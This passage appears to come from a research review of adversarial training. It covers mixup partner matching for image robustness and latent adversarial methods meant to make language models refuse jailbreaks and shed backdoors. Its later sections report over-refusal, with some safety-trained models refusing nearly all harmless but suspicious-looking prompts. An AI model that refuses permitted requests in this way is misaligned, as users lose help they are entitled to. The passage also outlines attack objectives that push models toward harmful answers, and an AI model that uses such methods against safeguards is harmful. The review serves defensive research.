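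The batches may have to be enormous. For a surface with d dimensions, the bound on the typical distance between partners shrinks as k^(−1/d), the same slow rate as Kim and Kwon's bound. With ten dimensions, halving the bound requires a batch 1,024 times larger. The experiments used a k of at most 64, so the theorem describes a tendency and can't explain their results by itself.

#### Crossing between clusters

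Another result counts the cross-cluster matches. If the two batches have rᵢ and sᵢ points in cluster i, and the clusters are compact and well separated, the number is

½ Σᵢ |rᵢ − sᵢ|

In the example, the number of matches that cross between clusters is ½(|2 − 1| + |1 − 2|) = 1. For two equally common clusters, the average number of crossings is at most √(k/2). With k = 32, at most 4 of the 32 matches cross on average, compared with 16 under random matching. As k grows, the number of crossings rises, but the share of matches that cross falls.

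Greenewald and colleagues state the formula for any number of clusters, but with three or more it gives only the minimum number of crossings. If both batches also have a point at 5 from a third class, C, the formula still gives one crossing. But matching 1 with 5 and 5 with 9.5 gives a total squared distance of 36.25, while matching 1 with 9.5 and the two points at 5 with each other gives 72.25. Optimal transport therefore makes two short crossings instead of one long one. For m clusters, the true number can be up to m − 1 times the formula's value, so the share of crossings still falls as k grows.

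The extra crossing is useful here because mixing 1 with 9.5 would put a point labelled half A and half B at 5.25, in the middle of class C. The two short crossings have midpoints at 3 and 7.25, in the gaps between neighbouring classes. Random matching doesn't rule out the long crossing, and it can also mix two examples of one class into a point that belongs to another.

By a further theorem, cross-cluster matches in large batches almost always join the facing edges of the clusters. This result depends on squaring the distances. With unsquared distances, the example has a tie, because matching 1 with 9.5 and 9 with 10 gives a total distance of 9.5, and so does matching 1 with 10 and 9 with 9.5.

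#### Accuracy

In the final version of their paper (2023), Greenewald and colleagues compare test errors over 20 training runs, using the best settings tried for each method. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Dataset | No mixup | Mixup | k-mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.18 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 18.91 | 18.91 | 18.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 38.50 | 37.58 | 35.67 |
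| Spoken commands, LeNet | 12.26 | 11.43 | 10.32 |

k-mixup had one more setting to tune, but that doesn't explain its lead, since k = 16 gave the best result in all four rows. It doesn't help everywhere. On a small dataset of heart recordings, training without mixup had the lowest error.

Closer partners also mean smaller changes to each example, which could explain the gains. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 with α = 1, going from k = 1 to k = 32 roughly halved the mean squared distance from a mixed image to the nearer of its two partners. The 2023 version therefore raised α along with k to keep the average size of the change constant. k-mixup still usually did better, so the choice of partner seems to matter apart from the size of the change.

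Choosing the closest partners is not enough, though. Picking partners from each CIFAR-10 image's 16 nearest neighbours gave an error 0.09 percentage points higher than picking them at random, which the researchers attribute to the lack of matches between classes.

The matching takes little time. With k = 32 on CIFAR-10, computing the distances and solving the matching added about 1.2 seconds to each pass through the data, which took more than 30 seconds.

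#### Robustness

The same paper tested random noise and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of size ε. Under strong noise, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 62.1% without mixup, 74.1% with ordinary mixup and 78.4% with k = 16. Under FGSM at 8/255, accuracy was 51.5% with ordinary mixup and 56.7% with k = 16. The 2021 results were less consistent. On MNIST, for example, k = 8 lowered accuracy under the largest attack from 77.1% to 69.3%.

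Greenewald and colleagues left out PGD because it was too strong for such methods and, in their view, a questionable stand-in for natural changes in the data. That is a fair choice for a study of augmentation, but the FGSM results are little evidence of worst-case robustness. For example, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* that ordinary mixup raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 43.1% to 67.4% under FGSM, but only from zero to 0.7% under 20-step PGD with the same budget.

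*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang et al., 2021) proves that minimising the mixup loss approximately minimises an upper bound on an adversarial loss, and offers this as an explanation for robustness to attacks such as FGSM. The PGD result shows that any protection this gives is far too weak at 8/255.

### Mixing before or after the attack

Interpolated adversarial training combines mixup with PGD attacks. At each step, it computes an ordinary mixup loss on clean images. It then attacks each image separately with PGD, mixes the attacked images in random pairs, and computes a second loss on the mixtures. The network trains on the average of the two losses. On a large CIFAR-10 network, Lamb and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 87.7% with adversarial training to 93.6% with the interpolated version, while accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed at 45.1%.

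AutoAttack gave a less favourable result. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a smaller network.

| Training | Clean | 7-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.9 | 44.6 | 33.7 |
| Feature scattering | 89.5 | 50.5 | 32.7 |
| TRADES | 72.5 | 45.0 | 40.4 |

Interpolation gained 4.0 points on clean images but lost 3.7 under AutoAttack. With an ℓ2 budget, however, it gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack. Feature scattering ranked first under PGD but last under AutoAttack, which matches the earlier evaluations.

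Lamb and colleagues also proved that, once the model classifies the attacked training images correctly, their mixed adversarial loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a somewhat larger perturbation. The bound applies to the training loss, so it doesn't conflict with lower accuracy on attacked test images.

Mixing after the attack also weakens the perturbations. With equal weights, the mixed image's perturbation is (δᵢ + δⱼ)/2. PGD pushes most colour values up or down by the full ε, so the two perturbations cancel wherever their signs are opposite. If the signs are unrelated, this removes the perturbation from about half of the colour values. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* that, in general, a mixture of two worst-case perturbations need not be the worst perturbation of the mixture,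 so they mix first and attack the result.

*Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) compared the two orders and added a joint attack, which perturbs both partners to raise the loss on their mixture. The full version of the attack also chooses the mixing weight. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
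|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 83.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| Joint attack, fixed weight | 80.5 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| Joint attack, chosen weight | 79.8 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

Neither simple order beats adversarial training without mixup under AutoAttack. The full method gains 1.4 points under this attack but loses 3.5 points on clean images. On a larger network, its AutoAttack gain is only 0.7 points.

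Bunk and colleagues credit the gain to a wider search of the space between examples. That explanation works only when the attack can vary the weight t. When t is fixed, the combined change t·δᵢ + (1 − t)·δⱼ can be any change of size up to ε, so the joint attack can reach exactly the same images as an attack on the finished mixture. The 1.1-point difference between those two rows must come from details of the search or from chance.

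### Choosing partners that the attack can beat

The partners in all these adversarial methods are random. Guided interpolation instead selects them by how vulnerable they are. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, noticed that as training goes on, the attack succeeds on fewer and fewer training images, and that robust accuracy starts to fall at about the same time. Their method replenishes the supply of hard examples:

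1. During each pass through the data, record the images on which the attack succeeds.
2. In the next pass, mix random pairs of these images half and half, labels included.
3. Attack the mixtures along with the original images, and train on both in equal numbers.

An attack on a mixture counts as successful only if the model predicts a class that neither partner belongs to. By this measure, about 90% of the guided mixtures remained vulnerable throughout training, a much higher share than with random partners. Training on guided mixtures also gave higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than ordinary mixup or no mixup.

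Selecting vulnerable partners makes the training examples harder but not more realistic. Two images near decision boundaries may have nothing else in common, and their blend can look as unnatural as any other.

Chen and colleagues also argue for the fixed half-and-half weight because random weights teach a model to change its confidence gradually from one class to the next, whereas a robust model should give constant predictions around each example. But a gradual change doesn't necessarily cause more errors. In the two-cluster example, a model whose confidence in B rises steadily between 0 and 10 switches its answer at 5, so an attacker can fool it on exactly the same points as a model that changes abruptly at 5. The stronger argument for guided interpolation is therefore that it supplies vulnerable examples.

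### Using a partner only for direction

Halfway mixing moves an example much further than a normal attack could. In the two-cluster example, the point at 1 moves by 4.25, to 5.25. A normal attack with a budget of 0.5 could move it only to 1.5, and its label would not need to change.

Adversarial interpolation training perturbs an image within the usual budget ε so that its features move closer to its partner's in cosine distance. The released implementation, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, uses a one-step attack and takes the partner from the same batch after shuffling, so the matching is effectively random.

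As the image moves towards its partner, its label moves away from the partner's class. Half of the label's weight stays on the image's own class, and the other half is spread evenly over every class except the partner's. If a CIFAR-10 cat moves towards a dog, the new label is about 56% cat, 0% dog and 5.6% for each of the other eight classes. This trains the model not to shift its prediction towards the partner's class.

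*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the opposite choice. It mixes two images, attacks the mixture towards a chosen class, and gives that class a share of the label, so the model has to recognise the perturbation as a sign of that class. A person would see no dog in a cat photograph perturbed by 8/255 towards the dog class. Both labels describe the picture wrongly, and only experiments can show whether they help.

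The partner can also help train the model after the attack. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) use the style and content of an image from another class to create the perturbation. They then train the model to move the attacked image closer to its original and away from the partner.

Adversarial interpolation, which has 90.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, but Croce and Hein measured 36.45% with AutoAttack. It was one of only eight results, out of the 49 they rechecked, that fell by more than 30 points. The drop fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that heavy label smoothing can make PGD evaluations of a defence misleading.

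That is almost the same as feature scattering, which chooses partners by transport instead of at random and moves images away from them. The methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the results give no sign that the transport matching helped.

A partner's direction also has a basic limit. If g is the gradient of the loss, a short move of length ε at an angle θ to g raises the loss by about

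ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Over a short distance, moving toward a partner cannot raise the loss more than following the gradient, for which cos θ = 1. Over a longer distance, moving toward a partner can still raise the loss more if the loss curves and the steepest path ends at a low local maximum.

### Which wrong class should the attack aim at?

The partner can be a class instead of an image. Bilateral adversarial training, a 2019 method, perturbs both the image and its label. It moves the image toward the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. Finding this class takes one pass through the network, and it is a more sensible target than a random class, which the perturbation may not be able to reach.

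But the most likely wrong class is not always the easiest to reach. The distance to class c is approximately

(z_y − z_c) / ‖∇(z_y − z_c)‖

where z_y is the correct logit and z_c is the logit of class c. Suppose a cat's logit is 1 above the dog logit and 2 above the deer logit. If the gap to "dog" closes by 1 per unit of movement and the gap to "deer" by 4, then "dog" is 1 unit away and "deer" only 0.5. With a budget of 0.7, an attack aimed at the most confusing class fails, although the model is vulnerable.

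A training attack that always picks one class can miss errors like this. AutoAttack reduces this risk by trying several classes in turn. Croce and Hein measured 29.35% robust accuracy for the bilateral model, half the 58.6% originally reported, and 92.8% clean accuracy.

### Attacks that stay on the data manifold

Blending images pixel by pixel often produces something unrealistic even when the partners are similar. An on-manifold attack uses an image generator instead. The generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The attacker finds the code of the original image and looks for the change ζ, no larger than a limit ρ, that gives the highest loss:

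maximise over ζ: L(θ, G(z + ζ), y)

The result is always an image that the generator G can produce, so its realism depends on G. Many generators, including most generative adversarial networks (GANs), can't reproduce every photograph exactly, so the image may change noticeably before the attack begins. Lau and colleagues avoid this with a normalising flow, a generator that can also run backwards to recover an exact code for any image.

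However, a flow has a code for every possible image, including pure noise. The generator can therefore output unrealistic images, and realism depends entirely on keeping ρ small.

#### Do realistic perturbations protect against worst-case ones?

Training on realistic examples probably won't protect a model against small unrealistic changes. Suppose the data has two coordinates, and the second is always zero. Class A lies at (1, 0) and class B at (−1, 0), and a model predicts A when x₁ + 100·x₂ is positive. Realistic changes affect only x₁, so the model withstands any realistic change smaller than 1. But changing x₂ by 0.011 in the right direction flips its prediction. Training on realistic examples never exposes the weight of 100, because x₂ is zero in all of them.

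Training against every change up to 0.1 would reduce that weight, but it wouldn't prepare the model for a realistic move of 0.5.

Lau and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a version of ImageNet made entirely of generated images, whose exact codes are known. The table shows percentage accuracy, with a pixel budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean | 50-step PGD | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
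| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Pixel and on-manifold attacks | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |
| Both changes in one image, with mixup | 73.7 | 50.9 | 23.9 |

Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against on-manifold ones. Adding on-manifold examples nearly tripled that protection and raised clean accuracy, but slightly lowered accuracy under PGD. Lau and colleagues state that on-manifold examples alone do not defend against pixel attacks. Their attack tests don't measure this directly, since every defence they tested also used pixel perturbations in training. The failure of ordinary mixup under PGD gives their claim some support, although mixup doesn't search for hard examples.

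Combining the two kinds of change improved worst-case robustness on CIFAR-10. Without mixup, training with the combined attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.5%, from 44.7% with pixel attacks alone. Doubling the pixel budget during training gave a similar 47.3% but cut clean accuracy to 68.9%, compared with 82.8% for the combined attack. The combined attack also led to 59.7% accuracy against elastic distortions, compared with 47.1% for the doubled budget. These distortions bend an image slightly, and none of the models had trained on them.

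These benefits depended on an accurate generator. When Lau and colleagues replaced the flow with a GAN, accuracy fell to 76.4% on clean images and 43.1% under AutoAttack, both lower than with pixel attacks alone.

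## How are prompts matched with perturbations and target answers in language models?

PGD can't run on text itself because it works by making small changes, such as brightening a pixel slightly. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between "cat" and "dog". A defence can search over actual tokens instead, but this is slow. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a defence that does so needs 6,558 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training in refusing harmful requests.

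A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and each later layer turns these lists into new ones, called activations. Because these numbers are continuous, an attack can change them by any amount and follow the gradient, so many defences train on perturbed embeddings or on latent perturbations deeper in the network.

The target answer also matters more than in image classification. A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine wrong answers for each image, and any of them counts as an error. A language model has countless possible answers, and most of the wrong ones are harmless. If someone asks for help with a crime and the model replies with a cake recipe, it has failed to refuse but has done no damage. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a prompt mainly as a possible trigger for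 harmful output, rather than as an input whose label must stay the same. The developer has to choose both a perturbation for each prompt and the answer that the perturbation should produce.

### Raising the loss on a good answer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the network in two. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, train the model to solve

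minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the usual min-max problem with the perturbation applied inside the network. It also keeps identity matching, since each prompt has its own perturbation and its own good answer, y. The attack is untargeted, so it makes the good answer less likely without favoring any particular alternative.

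Casper and colleagues want to protect against failures that the developer hasn't found, rather than against attackers who can edit activations. They think a failure that is hard to trigger with an input may be easier to trigger by changing activations. On ImageNet, they tested networks with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In some experiments with a text generator, both kinds of training made a hidden backdoor stronger.

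### Matching each prompt with two answers

The targeted form of LAT needs three pieces of text for each example: a harmful request x, a harmful answer r and a safe refusal c. The attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with r and c swapped, while the perturbation stays in place.

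To see the difference from the untargeted form, suppose the model has only three possible answers and the attack can choose between two perturbations.

| Perturbation | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The untargeted attack picks A because the loss on the refusal is higher there (1.61, compared with 1.20 at B). The model then learns to refuse instead of producing nonsense, but training does not address its dangerous weakness at B. The targeted attack picks B because its loss is lower there (0.87, compared with 2.53 at A).

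Sheshadri and colleagues used other language models to generate the requests and both answers to each one, so no algorithm has to match requests with answers. The attack runs PGD on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 budget. It perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the model train on different answers. An additional loss on unperturbed harmless conversations keeps the model useful.

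They combined LAT with perturbations of the embeddings and tested the result with six kinds of attack. The table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B, an open model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Attack success, average of six | Attack success, worst of six | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 100 |
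| Refusal training | 6.0 | 14.3 | 63.9 | 100 |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 1.8 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 99.8 |

The combined method takes nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. An untargeted version harmed ordinary performance less and was about as robust against most attacks, but it was much less robust against two others.

A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the success rates depend on the choice of judge. Using a different judge raised the original model's measured failure rate under one attack from 8.9% to 54.0%, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar.

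Targeted LAT also helped remove backdoors, which make a model answer harmfully when a prompt contains a secret keyword. The training prompts did not contain the keyword, so the perturbations had to substitute for it. On one of five models, the average safety score of answers to prompts with the keyword rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 with the same training plus LAT.

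#### The cost to ordinary performance

Other researchers have found much larger side effects from LAT than those in the table. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama 2 model trained with LAT answered only 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 96.2% on their own harmless requests. On Llama 3, LAT cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%, although the MMLU score fell by less than two points. A model trained with LAT also refused 99.6% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

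How much the training degrades the model depends on the test and on how the developer tunes the training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the method is hard to configure, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A low attack success rate means little unless the same model also gets a hard test of over-refusal, since attacks never succeed on a model that refuses everything.

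### Starting from the harmful answer

Targeted LAT searches only around the requests on a fixed list. But a model that resists strong attacks on a listed request may still comply when a user rephrases that request in an ordinary way. Hu and colleagues call this a gap in data coverage, which a better search around the same prompts won't fix.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), reverses the matching. It fixes a harmful answer y and draws varied prompts that would plausibly lead to it. The prompts come from a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers together and can therefore fill in either one given the other. DAT then perturbs the embeddings of each prompt and trains the model to refuse:

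average over y, and over prompts x drawn given y, of [ the maximum over δ of the loss at x + δ ] + a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts

For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the undefended model. DAT sets no perturbation budget, so only the number of attack steps limits the size of δ.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The last column shows the share of requests that the model answered on XSTest, which tests whether models are overly cautious.

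| Training | Worst of four other attacks | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any of the five | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding perturbations only | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT (token search and embeddings) | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion-generated prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

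At least one attack succeeds against DAT 36% of the time, compared with 77% for the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the figures are 18% and 75%. But the whole lead comes from diffusion-generated prompts, and DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. It has no clear advantage against the other four attacks. The result shows that earlier defences missed a large class of readable prompts, but not how well DAT would do against natural prompts from another source.

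Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion-generated prompts from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues also compared the 16 best prompts with the 16 worst. The best gave 78% robustness and the worst 39%. They conclude that training requires likely prompts. However, the filter selected prompts that made the model give harmful answers, and a prompt can do that without being natural. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training prompts need to be effective than that they need to be realistic.

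A theorem limits how much the average worst-case loss can change when generated prompts replace real ones. Let τ be the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for a harmful answer. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. If the loss has absolute value at most M, the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 2Mτ. For example, the bound is 0.2 when M = 1 and τ = 0.1. The experiments don't measure τ, and drawing more prompts doesn't reduce it, because it depends on the generator.

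### Training on statements about character

Both earlier methods need a collection of harmful answers. Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which Le and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses no harmful requests, only 66 short statements, mostly from personality questionnaires. The model has to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and disagree with the other 21. The latent attack pushes the model towards the wrong response, and training restores the right one.

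On Llama 3, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 21% to 2%, close to the 1% for targeted LAT. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 73.7%, almost the same as the original model's. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell only from 17% to 14%. Le and colleagues report that ordinary performance fell by at most 0.9%, but their table shows Llama 3's conversation quality score falling from 0.794 to 0.734. The model also refused 97.3% of harmless prompts that look harmful, hardly better than LAT.

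In a July follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used only negative statements and matched each with the reply "I do not agree with this statement". They report attack success near zero on Qwen3-8B. The model refused 66% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 53% for the original and 99% for LAT. Training took minutes on one graphics processor. The 66 statements replace 4,947 harmful requests and the 165,297 harmless examples that LAT used to repair ordinary performance.

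#### Does it matter which answer goes with which statement?

Merzouk and colleagues tested the matching directly, which is rare in this field. In separate variants, they inverted all the answers, shuffled them at random, used traits unrelated to safety, or used all 3,767 statements in the questionnaire collection. Each variant could eventually reach a low attack success rate, but only with severe damage to ordinary performance. When attack success first fell to 5%, models trained on the negative statements with correct answers kept at least 19% more of their score on a short version of MMLU than models trained on any of the variants.

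So the right matching preserves ability, but even a wrong one can lower attack success. A model that learns to agree with "I insult people" has not learned good character, and attacks on it probably succeed less often because the model is generally damaged. In the May experiments, however, flipping the answers raised the success of one attack from 26% to 38%, while the correct answers lowered it to 6%. Different training lengths might explain this, since the July variants became resistant only as their performance broke down.

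Random shuffling is also a weak test here. With only two possible replies, a shuffle still gives at least half of the statements the right one on average.

Merzouk and colleagues don't know why disagreement with bad traits works better than agreement with good ones. They suggest that disagreement changes the activations in fewer directions, but they have not tested this. All their models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not design an attack specifically against LPA.

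### Giving one prompt many perturbations

A targeted attack always pulls the model towards the same answer, so it may rehearse one kind of failure again and again. A real model might comply directly, comply in another language, or comply while playing a role. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, published in October, learn 64 perturbation directions at once and name no harmful answer for any of them:

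1. Add direction vₖ to the activations at an early layer, at every position of the prompt.
2. Measure how this changes the activations at a later layer, and average the change over eight harmful prompts to get a column cₖ.
3. Adjust the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the table of all 64 columns.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts under every direction, and to answer harmless ones as before.

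The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values. It is larger when the columns are longer or point in different directions. For two columns of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are the same and 2 if they are at right angles. Averaging over prompts favors directions with consistent effects, because a direction that moves two prompts in opposite ways gets a column near zero.

The attack has no target answer, but training still uses the refusal as its target. The whole batch shares the same directions, so every prompt is paired with every direction, much as in uniform matching.

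The table averages results over seven attacks. The harm score runs from 0 to 100, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless prompts refused on the OR-Bench test.

| Model and measure | Original | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | 5.6 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, harm | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
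| Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | 10.0 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B, harm | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B, over-refusal | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The target-free method has the lowest harm score on all three models. Much of its lead comes from one attack that disguises requests as code, where the other defences barely improved on the original models. DAT is only slightly ahead of targeted LAT in this comparison, which did not include the diffusion-generated prompts that gave DAT its large lead elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested the target-free method on those prompts. The target-free method was also trained on 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so its over-refusal figures are for a kind of prompt it saw in training.

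Chen and colleagues found that the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 worked as well as all 512, and that both sets worked better than a single targeted direction. They credit the diversity of the directions. The result suggests that the other 448 were redundant, but to separate the effect of diversity from that of number, they would also need a run with 64 similar directions.

Diversity alone doesn't make perturbations effective. Before any optimisation, 64 random orthogonal directions produced very different changes in the later layer, but only 17% of the answers were harmful. After nine optimisation steps, the changes were somewhat less varied and 67% of the answers were harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the perturbation strength beyond the best setting made the attacks less effective and the trained model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

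### Do any of these methods use optimal transport?

None of these methods uses optimal transport, because none has to search for a minimum-cost coupling. In targeted LAT and LPA, the answers come with the prompts. DAT draws prompts for each answer separately, and the target-free method combines every prompt with every direction. Total variation distance can be written as a transport cost in which every move has a cost of 1, regardless of distance, but Hu and colleagues use it only in their theorem and never compute a coupling. None of the methods limits the attacker with a shared transport budget either.

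Transport matching is therefore untested for these defences. The experiments give no reason to expect that it would help or that it would fail.

### Could a real prompt produce the perturbed activations?

A prompt almost certainly can't reproduce perturbed activations exactly. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, each of which produces one set of activations, while the space of possible activations is continuous. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, which adds one fixed vector to the activations at every position, and proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the steered activations. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the activations match another prompt's at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

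The researchers checked this on three small models. A search algorithm recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations. When the activations were steered, it found no match even for the first token, and the nearest prompt was usually the original. Some long prompts made a model behave much as steering did, but their activations were further from the steered ones than the plain request's were.

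The target-free method adds its directions as steering does. LAT is less restricted because it can perturb each position differently. In principle, with a large enough budget, it could turn one prompt's activations into those of another prompt of the same length. But the attack's objective doesn't include similarity to real prompts, so nothing makes the optimization stop at such a point.

The theorem shows that perturbed activations are "unrealistic" in the weak sense that they don't exactly match natural ones. A photograph with its colours rounded differently is unrealistic in this sense too, since no camera recorded that exact image. How close the perturbed activations come to natural ones matters more, but Mishra and colleagues leave that for later work.

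A perturbation within a fixed budget can still be far from natural activations. If natural activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a perturbation of length 1 is small in the first direction and large in the second. Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch, to keep them out of irrelevant regions. They also tried rescaling the distance for each neuron, but it made no clear difference. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the perturbations to match the natural variation in activations. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

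Casper and colleagues regard the lack of realism as useful, because it lets training reach failures for which nobody has found a prompt. The evidence that this helps on real prompts is mixed. Mishra and colleagues found that a LAT-trained model resisted a simple prompt attack every time, while steering still succeeded in 91% of cases. Steering is a concern mainly for companies that publish their model's weights, because users who can only type prompts cannot do it. In the DAT experiments, training on embedding perturbations alone gave little protection against diffusion-generated prompts, and training on those prompts alone gave little protection against an attack that tries many random variations of a request.
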